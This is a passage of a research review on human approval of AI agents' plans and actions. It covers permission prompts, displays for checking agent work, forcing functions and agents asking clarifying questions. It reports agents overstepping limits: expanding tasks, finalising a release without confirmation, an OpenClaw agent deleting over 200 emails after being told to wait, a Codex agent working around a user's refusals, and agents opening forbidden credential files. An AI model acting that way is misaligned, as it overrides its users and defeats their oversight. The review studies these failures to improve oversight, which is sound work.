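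More importantly, the study could count only objections that people typed, so it missed cases where developers quietly fixed the agent's work or put up with it. Tang and colleagues also excluded preferences and values as such, because chat logs can't reliably reveal them. Unstated preferences could therefore cause a much larger share of the trouble than 12%.

Overreach has a similar mix of causes. In about two-thirds of overreach episodes, the agent expanded the task, often by treating a question as an order or adding parts nobody had asked for. But 39% of overreach episodes also involved a misreading of what the developer wanted, so it isn't always possible to tell whether an agent ignored the limits of a task or misjudged them.

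Most episodes wasted effort and reduced trust but did no damage. The agent caused damage that was easy to reverse in about 8% of episodes, and damage that was hard to reverse in only 11. In most of those 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation.

Where the conversation showed how a problem ended, the agent fixed it after the developer objected in 91% of cases and without prompting in 3%. Tang and colleagues infer from this that safety currently depends on developers paying attention. The study's design exaggerates this dependence because it counted a problem only if the developer had objected. Problems that an agent noticed and fixed by itself would mostly be missing from the data.

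### How developers describe their own approvals

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Larissa Salerno and colleagues asked people why they click, which logs can't show. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 software practitioners who used agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 participants, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because it was self-reported. One interviewee called careful reading exhausting. Another said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

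People checked some requests more carefully than others. About 77% looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Two-thirds were less likely to grant something that didn't fit the task. Judging whether a request fits draws on the requester's own knowledge, but it catches only actions that look out of place, so it would miss the 19:10 flight, which fits Ruth's task.

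Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. These developers rarely watched an agent in action. Instead, they put much of their effort into planning with it before it started, by breaking up the task, questioning its choices and revising drafts. One would write the crucial piece of code himself if the agent kept misunderstanding what was needed when it planned.

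They did this to avoid repairs later, which supports the idea that people reject plans because they see planning as the time to make decisions. Planning could still leave gaps, because developers didn't always know beforehand how much detail an agent needed. One said it was hard to turn scattered ideas into a coherent request in the seconds it takes to type a prompt.

Several of these developers then treated the approved plan as an accurate account of the work that followed. "I just look at the plan," one said, explaining that he ignored what the agent did in between. This saves time if the agent keeps to the plan. But in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the most common complaint was that the agent had broken a stated rule, so a requester can judge a plan carefully and still get work they never approved.

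Developers also tended to trust agents in areas they didn't know well. One released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted he wasn't qualified to judge Go. He could still have judged whether the feature did what he wanted.

Both studies have narrow samples. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose heavy users with generous resources, who mostly gave agents small tasks. Their interviews also predate the current products by more than a year. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and the people who volunteered may have had unusually strong opinions about permissions. Neither study compared what people said with what they did.

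### What a yes or a no leaves open

Salerno and colleagues' participants also answered similar requests differently depending on the circumstances, so a person's repeated approvals do not establish a stable preference. In the survey, 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where mistakes could do little damage, and 31% were more careful at work than on personal projects. In the interviews, a developer facing a three-hour deadline said he wouldn't read anything. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests looked alike.

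If an agent asks the last of these developers to approve the same command twenty times, he might say yes each time for different reasons. Perhaps he examined the first three requests and found them harmless, then clicked through ten more in an isolated test environment and seven on a Friday afternoon before a release. His approvals would mostly reflect those circumstances, so it would be wrong for software to infer that he always wants the command to run and apply that to a live system, where he might have refused. Clicking "don't ask again" has the same weakness because it makes an answer permanent even though the reason for it may have been temporary.

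Refusals pose a different problem because people can mean different things by them. One interviewee, using Codex in a mode where it was supposed to ask permission, refused several of its requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but carried on with the task. He felt that it had worked around his refusals, and he couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits he had tried to set.

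The agent was right to find another route if he objected only to particular commands, but it defied him if he objected to what those commands were meant to achieve. In an example from Salerno and colleagues, a user may refuse to let an agent open a file of passwords, or may want it to avoid anything that requires a password at all. Pressing "deny" could mean either. If Ruth rejects the 19:10 flight and the agent offers the 19:40, it has respected her refusal of that flight but ignored her reason. If it gave up on flying altogether, it would have inferred too much from the same click.

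This also makes refusal rates harder to interpret. A user who objects to an approach but can refuse only individual commands may refuse five times as the agent tries variations, while a user who explains the objection after the first refusal may refuse only once.

People ignored prompts long before agents existed. Studies of Android permission requests found that users paid limited attention and understood little of what they were granting. Research on browser warnings found that the way a warning is presented affects how people respond, and that repetition dulls their attention. In hospitals, prescribing software warns about drug interactions so often that doctors routinely override it, a problem known as alert fatigue. An override can be correct, as when a doctor knows that a patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Salerno and colleagues point out that with agents, the user must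 judge whether an action fits the task as well as whether it is dangerous.

### An agent that was told to confirm first

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for her answer.

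Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of messages in which Yue ordered the agent to stop. She couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Compaction may have removed the instruction to wait, or the agent may have retained it and acted anyway.

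These accounts all rest on what Yue posted. She works on making AI systems follow instructions, so inexperience with the technology is an unlikely explanation. The case shows that an agent can skip an approval step the requester explicitly asked for. The test period also guaranteed little, because the real inbox was larger and may have triggered a process that the test inbox never did.

One incident can't show how often this happens, because thousands of people could have given the same instruction without trouble and posted nothing about it. But it does help identify a cause worth fixing, which is that Yue's instruction was evidently only text for the model to follow, and nothing in the software prevented the deletions. A mail program that refused to delete anything until she pressed a button would have protected her even if the model forgot what she had said. Most of the few irreversible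 episodes that Tang and colleagues found also involved agents crossing an explicit limit, so hers is not an isolated case.

Yue's preference was in the record, however, so any reviewer who still had her message could have blocked the deletions. The clean-up of old branches described earlier is closer to Ruth's problem, because it was wrong given what the user had meant. Anthropic describes the incident only briefly and doesn't say whether anyone saw a prompt before the agent deleted the branches. If nobody did, the remedy is to make the agent ask. But if someone approved the deletion, asking again in the same way might well have got the same answer.

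## Experiments on what the approver is shown

If asking again in the same way would get the same answer, designers can change what the approver sees. They can list the agent's assumptions, link its claims to evidence, state the consequences of approval, or have the approver answer a question first. In most tests of these designs, people check an agent's finished answer instead of a plan, because answers are easier to score. The results are still relevant to plans, because in both cases the approver has to notice a choice the agent made without mentioning it.

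### The price of an aquarium pass

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that works in a web browser. Magentic-UI shows the user a plan, a running account of its actions (called a trace), screenshots and a final summary. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

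In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer.

The answer depends on facts the question leaves out. The aquarium's prices vary by day, and Washington residents have their own rates. The agent couldn't always find the child's price, and in six attempts it estimated it. Invented prices show how much these choices matter. Suppose the passes cost $360 in total and the two-year-old gets in free.

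| What the agent assumes | Four visits with daily tickets | Saving from the passes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-residents, weekends | 4 × (45 + 45 + 25) = $460 | $100 |
| Non-residents, weekdays | 4 × (35 + 35 + 25) = $380 | $20 |
| Residents, weekdays | 4 × (30 + 30 + 25) = $340 | −$20 |
| Residents, weekdays, child's price guessed at $30 | 4 × (30 + 30 + 30) = $360 | $0 |

Any reviewer could look up the child's price, and one who had the family's address could check residency. But only the family can say whether it will go at weekends, and it may not have decided. Three participants noticed that prices varied by day, and they wanted different fixes: the average price, the highest price, or weekend prices only.

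Participants missed most of the agent's assumptions. Of the six people whose agent guessed the child's price, three noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. Only two participants realised that the agent had treated them as non-residents, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had specified otherwise, so the 10 failures in 12 may understate how often the answer was wrong for the person asking.

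The agent's assumptions seem to have depended on the website's layout. On the Seattle Children's Museum site, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the visitor lived in Washington. It consistently assumed that the visitor lived elsewhere when using the aquarium's site, which has a box for residents to tick. Ruth's agent might likewise choose the 19:10 because the airline lists it first.

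### Criteria that change during review

Some participants started without a fixed idea of the right result. Several changed their goal after seeing some or all of the agent's work, for example by adding dishes to a restaurant order once they had seen the menu, or by asking for a different format. One person, whose agent had found five of six tuna recipes, noticed that one was missing and decided that five was "probably good enough".

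A person who adds a dish seems to have discovered they wanted it by seeing what was available, whereas a person who settles for five recipes may not have cared about the sixth, or not enough to send the agent back. A log would record both simply as acceptance of the final result.

Changing criteria also make displays hard to test. In the first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues judged each result against the participant's revised goal. In the next two, they chose questions that had a right answer and told participants to imagine having asked them. This let them score the displays, but as in the earlier experiments, no participant had private wishes about the result.

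### Three ways to summarise the work

The second study compared three displays that summarised a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer briefly in text, with links to screenshots. The third display listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a museum member wouldn't want to bring guests. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and for some tasks "insufficient information" also counted as a right judgment.

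| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is weak evidence, because each display had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The errors in the flowchart tasks may have been harder to find. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgments, so a few different answers could have changed the ranking.

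Participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by the agent's method. "The steps it followed from the plan seem logical," one wrote. This is a bad sign for plan approval, because a plan consists mostly of steps. There is nothing wrong with the sequence Ruth's agent proposes: search for flights, choose one, pay and send her the ticket.

A list of assumptions suits Ruth's problem better, because it shows where the agent filled a gap in the request. If the screen showed "Assumed: any return after the meeting is acceptable", she would have a good chance of remembering the pick-up. But the agent would have to recognise that it had assumed this and decide it was worth mentioning. Booking a flight also involves assumptions about luggage, seats, airports and refunds, and if the agent listed them all, Ruth would have another long text to skim.

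### Faster checks and greater confidence

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the best features into one display. It listed requirements and assumptions, linked each to the relevant part of the trace, and marked every requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers were wrong.

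Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one, but there were so few cases that the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Overall accuracy was similar, at 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from correct answers, two of which participants had rejected with the old display.

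Participants missed as many errors with the new display as with the old one, but they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. They rated their confidence in those cases at 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the display by hand and followed the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check things with a clear answer, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task in the browser, which could have hidden a real difference between the displays. Some doubted they would go to such trouble in everyday life.

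The test may also undervalue the list of assumptions. Three participants disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own. A requester with an unstated preference should react this way, but the scoring did not account for it.

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found a similar pattern with a different display. Their system picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters and search terms, so that the user can inspect and change them. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the system and 168 with ordinary source links. They caught 19 of 28 wrong answers with the system and 17 of 28 with the links, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with the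 system and 4.8 with the links. The researchers observed that some people checked only whether the agent had taken the expected actions.

*PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that marks an agent's evidence on the web page. People using it judged answers correctly 77% of the time, compared with 65% without it. Participants without the markings complained that they couldn't see the information they needed. Evidence may improve accuracy more when people would otherwise have little to check. The other two studies, which had less encouraging results, gave everyone a trace and a browser.

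### When an explanation helps

Researchers encountered this problem before agents became common. They hoped that if an AI system explained its advice, people would notice when the advice was wrong, but experiments repeatedly failed to show this. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) suggested that this was because checking the explanations in those experiments took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, a system might explain its estimate of a meal's calories by listing the calories in each ingredient, but a person who can't judge the total can't easily judge those numbers either.

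*AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of this research, reports that five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. This helps explain the results for agents, because a link makes it easy to confirm that a price appears on a page, but not that the agent found the cheapest ticket.

The check is easy for Ruth once she remembers the after-school club, but an explanation of how the agent compared fares wouldn't remind her of it. A line saying "You land in Edinburgh at 20:30" might remind her, because it describes her evening instead of the airline's timetable.

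### The consequence beside the requester's words

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tests the Cumulative Consent Ledger, a display built on a similar idea. The display quotes the user's original restriction word for word, next to one sentence describing what the pending action would do in combination with the agent's earlier steps. The sentence gives no verdict, and the approver can open the records it is based on.

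Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction. They made 960 decisions in all.

| What the approver saw | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
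| The same facts arranged as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The log reduced unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points compared with the plain prompt, and the ledger reduced them by a further 8.3 points. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger's additional reduction was estimated at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so its arrangement of the facts may have had no effect. This analysis was also exploratory, since the researchers had not registered it in advance. Where a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with the log and the same number with the ledger.

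The fuller displays also made people refuse more harmless requests, which matters more in real use, where bad requests are rarer than in the study. Suppose 20 requests in 1,000 are bad and people behave as they did in the study. With the ledger, they would stop about six more bad requests than with the plain prompt, but they would also refuse about 57 more harmless ones, roughly nine for each extra bad request stopped, and spend nearly five more hours reading. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for routine commands. In practice, people who seldom saw a bad request would probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

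The study is weaker evidence about requesters than its design suggests. Every restriction was written down, so an outsider could have judged the requests. The participants were also outsiders, applying rules that other people had supposedly set.

Quoting the requester also helps only with what she wrote. Ruth's screen would repeat "back the same day", which the 19:10 satisfies. The sentence about consequences could help her more if it covers the right consequence. The ledger's sentence covers things like where a file came from and who will receive it, and a version for travel would need to include when she gets home. People might trust a wrong or incomplete sentence too much, as they may have trusted the green ticks. The paper calls for a test with deliberately faulty statements.

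### Making people think before they answer

Another approach changes what the approver has to do by adding a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes the person reason about it. In medicine, checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested different ways of showing AI advice to 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photos of meals and chose a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

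These three forcing designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than explanations alone did. But participants still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have done better with no suggestion at all. They also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited most.

Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Forcing may therefore be least effective for the people most inclined to approve plans without checking them.

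Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing functions on plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, each with an AI's plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans had a planted flaw, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group picked a step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it. Another considered what would happen if a crucial step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

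The abstract reports that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered it missed the fewest flaws, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with people who answered the what-if question, not with those who were asked no question.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite. The odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions question were 0.45 times the odds with no question, so if 60% of judgments were accurate without it, about 40% would be accurate with it. But this analysis also reversed the raw results for the tasks, giving higher accuracy on flawed plans than on sound ones. The model may have swapped right and wrong judgments, in which case the question helped. As published, the experiment doesn't settle whether asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

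In separate interviews with 12 people, the assumptions question led some to see the plan differently. One realised that a plan favoured one stakeholder's view, although nothing in the task called for that. This resembles a preference-dependent failure, since another person could have wanted that emphasis. In the main experiment, people rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either alone, but those who answered both didn't miss significantly fewer flaws, so users' opinions are a poor guide to which design works.

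### Proposals still waiting for a test

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. They list many possible remedies, but they tested none and call for others to test them. Earlier research on other kinds of AI advice supports some of these ideas.

One proposal is to ask the approver an open question at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" The writing experiment instead asked what the AI had assumed and offered answers written by a model. Such answers can include only assumptions the model generates, and nothing in particular would prompt Ruth's agent to include child care. Asked about her own approval, Ruth could answer "that I needn't be home early". But she could also type "none", which is quicker, and by the fortieth prompt she might do so every time.

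Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing whether approvers are paying attention by planting known errors, which they call canaries, and counting how many the approvers miss. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers worked on much the same principle. The method suits errors that anyone would recognise. A designer could plant a preference-dependent failure only by knowing the preference, and if the software already had that information, the agent could follow it. An approver might also learn to catch wrong dates and dangerous commands while still missing the flight that clashes with her evening.

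They also suggest tracking how long people take over approvals. If review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, attention may be slipping. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their review times to look attentive. A fast review can also be sound, since a requester may need only two seconds to see that a return flight is too late.

Some of the proposals for organisations conflict with the requester's position as the only person who has the context to judge the plan. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, sharing long periods of oversight among several people, and keeping the approver separate from anyone who benefits from the output. These precautions make sense when any trained person can judge the work. But Ruth benefits from her own trip, so the last one would rule her out as approver, and a fresher, more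 impartial colleague without her context would still approve the 19:10.

Their pre-commitment proposal fits her case better. The approver records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, as one group did in the meal experiment, where the aim was to protect people's own judgment from the influence of the advice. If a requester writes down when she wants to be home before she sees any flights, the agent and any third-party reviewer can also use that information.

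## Tests with simulated users of whether agents ask about what was left unsaid

An agent could also find out when Ruth needs to be home by asking her. To test whether agents ask such questions, researchers need to know what a user left unsaid, and real logs rarely contain that. So they take a complete request, remove some details and give the agent the rest. A language model that has the complete request plays the user and answers the agent's questions. The researchers then check whether the agent noticed the missing details, asked about them and delivered something that fits the complete request.

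The simulated user can be as simple as a table of prepared answers, as in *ClarEval* (2026), a test for coding agents. If the researchers have removed the requirement to sort a list in descending order, any question about order gets the reply "Sort it descending." In *ABISS* (2026), a test for agents that write database queries, a panel of models first votes on whether a question addresses the missing information, raises a secondary technical point or contributes nothing. The simulated user then answers from the hidden information and states no preference on anything that information doesn't settle.

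Some tests have no user to reply, so they can show whether an agent notices missing information, but not what it would do with an answer.

### Requirements an agent could discover

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's test covers requirements that users expect but never state, and agents can't ask anything. A language model simulates the user's iPhone rather than the user, so the agent has to work out what the user would want by exploring the phone. In one scenario, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The phone is playing in stereo, with the balance far to the right. The agent has to switch to mono, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the sound changes to mono.

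The best of 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios. On average it met 72.7% of a scenario's requirements, which means it met a little under half of them in the scenarios it failed. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures and found that agents often acted without first checking things like the calendar or the current settings.

The test includes only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the 48.3% isn't an estimate of how often agents fail in everyday use. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. More thorough exploration would prevent many of these failures, but it wouldn't reveal Ruth's pick-up.

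### Which gaps make agents ask

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of gap in the instructions for 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder. The researchers wrote six defective versions of each task, in which the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent may not open) were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), with 20,160 runs in total. To succeed, an agent had to finish the task and obey every constraint in the complete version, including any that the researchers had removed.

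With complete instructions, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. With defective instructions they did much worse.

| What was wrong with the instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
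| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

An agent without a goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but an agent without the constraints can carry on. Agents missing the constraints finished about as often as agents with complete instructions (77.5% against 77.0%), but every finished run broke a rule the agent hadn't received. Ruth's six o'clock pick-up is a missing constraint, and her agent can search for flights, choose one and pay without running into a problem that would make it ask.

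The zero in the last row makes the tests look more like Ruth's case than they are. In one task, agents created a storage area correctly but also opened a file of administrator credentials. A cautious agent might have left that file alone without having to ask, and a third-party reviewer could have objected. The low rate of questions is more relevant to her case, because it suggests that agents rarely check for limits they can't see in the work itself.

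Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete task. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. These estimates are generous because they assume that asking one question would have recovered all the information the researchers removed.

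How often an agent asked depended heavily on the harness. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs with the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The larger of two DeepSeek models asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with another harness, OpenClaw. A company whose agent seldom asks may therefore be able to make it ask more often by changing the harness and keeping the same model.

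Huang and colleagues also counted tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Agents used about 107,000 tokens per run with complete instructions and about 174,000 when the context was unclear, probably because they spent more effort finding and comparing possible sources. By the same method of estimation, answers would save about 8,000 tokens where the context was ambiguous. They would add about 18,000 where the goal was missing, because an agent that learns its goal then has to do the work, so low token use may simply mean that the agent did little.

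### Asking, assuming or not noticing

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents that don't ask about missing information have still noticed it. They studied deep research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They first collected two weeks of questions from three junior researchers, who rewrote a question whenever the agent's report disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first. Of these 176, 45% added a limit such as a time period or population, 37% a precise term, and 33% a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to use.

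Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave them to three agents. Removing all of it lowered the reports' scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark, but the cited sources supported the claims about as well as before. One question asked about using a drug to stop bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the agent wrote mostly about coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking that report's citations would not have revealed that it answered the wrong question.

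The next table shows what the agents did when all three kinds of information were missing. The ranges cover the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went ahead | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When only the preferences were missing, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch never asked, and GPT-5.4 asked in at most 2.1% of runs. Report quality also fell less in this condition, and the drop was often not statistically significant, so the agents had less reason to ask. Most of these preferences concerned the form of the answer, and ignoring one would rarely have made a report useless the way a late flight is useless to Ruth.

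In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports whose agent noticed nothing missing. This doesn't mean that stating an assumption does harm. As Wen and colleagues suggest, agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, and large gaps reduce quality whatever the agent does. The scoring also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can read it and object.

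The main difference between stating an assumption and asking a question is whether the user will read it. Ruth's agent could note in its plan that it assumed any return flight would do, or it could ask when she needs to be home. Either way, the agent has to spot the gap. But it goes ahead with an assumption unless Ruth objects, whereas it waits for her to answer a question. In the earlier example with invented payoffs, a question she answers correctly yields 9.8, or 8.8 after subtracting 1 for the interruption. An assumption in a plan she has to approve anyway yields 2 + 7.8a, where a is the probability that she reads and corrects it. The question is therefore better unless a exceeds about 87%.

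Making an assumption is more attractive than asking when a mistake is easy to undo, or when there are too many gaps to ask about each one. It also matters where the assumption appears. Ruth can correct a line in a plan before anything happens, but a researcher who finds a wrong assumption in a finished report has to run the whole search again.

### Learning what a question is worth

Agents can learn to ask more questions, but it is harder to teach them which ones are worth asking. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from AM-BENCH's, illustrates this with two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline would help the agent choose between them, whereas asking which airline the user prefers would only reveal something about the user.

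They define the value of a question as

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where h is the conversation so far and z is the missing piece of information. Q is the score the agent can expect if it asks for z, and V is the score it can expect if it carries on as usual. The training estimates this difference by trying both:

1. At some point in a conversation, a model lists up to six pieces of information that seem to be missing, such as a budget or a travel date.
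2. The researchers run the conversation forward from that point five times, with the same hidden user goal each time. In two runs the agent carries on as usual, which may include asking questions of its own. In two it first asks the question that a second, much smaller network has picked, usually one it rates highly. In the fifth it first asks a different question, in case the small network has underrated it.
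3. They subtract the average score of the runs that carried on from the average score of the runs that asked. If carrying on scores 0.4 and 0.6, and asking scores 0.7 and 0.9, the question was worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.
4. The small network learns to predict these values from the conversation alone, without seeing the user's goal. The agent learns from the same scores which questions to choose and how to use the answers.
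5. The process repeats with the improved agent. A question becomes less valuable if the agent has learned to manage without the answer, and more valuable if it has learned to use the answer better.

The small network influences which questions the researchers test, so they reweight the results to keep a question from gaining influence just because it comes up more often. After training, the system asks the question with the highest value predicted by the small network, as long as that value is above zero. It repeats this after each answer until no question has a predicted value above zero, and then the agent carries on.

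A simpler method would reward questions for how much they reveal about the user. Huang and colleagues show how this can fail with an example in which an agent must predict a coin toss and can learn either the result or an unrelated random number between 1 and 1,000. The number carries about ten bits of information and the result only one, but only the result raises the agent's chance of being right above 50%. When they guided training with a measure of information instead of predicted value, the agent scored lower in all six settings they compared. In two of them, airline and telecom customer service, it did worse than with no guidance at all, perhaps because informative but useless questions used up turns it needed for the task.

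### Asking often and asking well

Huang and colleagues tested the method on IN3, a set of requests of which some are vague and others complete. The trained agent asked a question on 85.6% of the vague ones, but an agent that asked before every task would score 100%. A better measure also counts whether the agent starts work without asking when nothing is missing. By that measure, the trained agent made the right choice on 83.95% of all requests, compared with 65.7% before training. If half the requests were complete, an agent that always asked would be right only 50% of the time.

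An agent that knows when to ask can still ask about the wrong thing. On the vague requests in IN3, the trained agent recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance. On another benchmark, AskMind, it answered 48.4% of the tasks correctly but established every missing point in only 34.9%, so it must have reached some correct answers with part of the request unresolved. Working with missing details is good enough for a maths problem with a single answer, but it is less reliable for booking a flight.

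The agent also has to use the reply correctly. In one travel task, the simulated user wanted "the same airline logo on every plane." Before training, the agent copied this phrase into a malformed search. After training, it interpreted the phrase as a request to stay with one airline and found a suitable itinerary. The two versions would score the same on a test that only counted questions.

The model in these experiments, Qwen3-4B, is small, and it was still unreliable after training. It completed 35% of the airline customer service tasks, up from about 24%. The training also requires repeating the same conversation with the same user several times, with different questions each time, which is easy with a simulated user but nearly impossible with a real one.

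### A check with 76 people

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant that writes descriptions for an image generator on simulated users, then tested it with real ones. For training, they took very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between one and 15 details, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The simulated user answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description, compared with its average over 32 attempts at the same request, so details that were easy to guess earned little credit.

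When allowed one question per hidden detail, the assistant recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. Without questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. The trained assistant stopped too soon when it could decide how many questions to ask, and recovered fewer details than when the number was fixed.

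In the human study, 76 people completed six rounds each. In every round, they looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they wanted.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Tokens used by the assistant | 5,563 | 2,698 |
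| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

Skills the assistant learned from simulated users carried over to real people, who got closer matches in less time and with about half the computation. The gains in similarity were small in absolute terms (a perfect match would score 1), but they were larger with the trained assistant on all four of the study's similarity measures.

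However, the simulation was wrong about when people would stop answering questions. Pranav M R and colleagues had modelled impatience by making some simulated users stop at random, with the chance of stopping rising as the questions went on. Real people stopped earlier with the better, trained assistant. The researchers suspect that people stop once they feel they have conveyed enough. The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer on average, so some people may have stopped because answering them was more work. The study measured time and words but not how demanding people found the questions.

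Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so they did not have to remember or decide what they wanted. Remembering and deciding are the hardest parts of answering a question about one's own evening.

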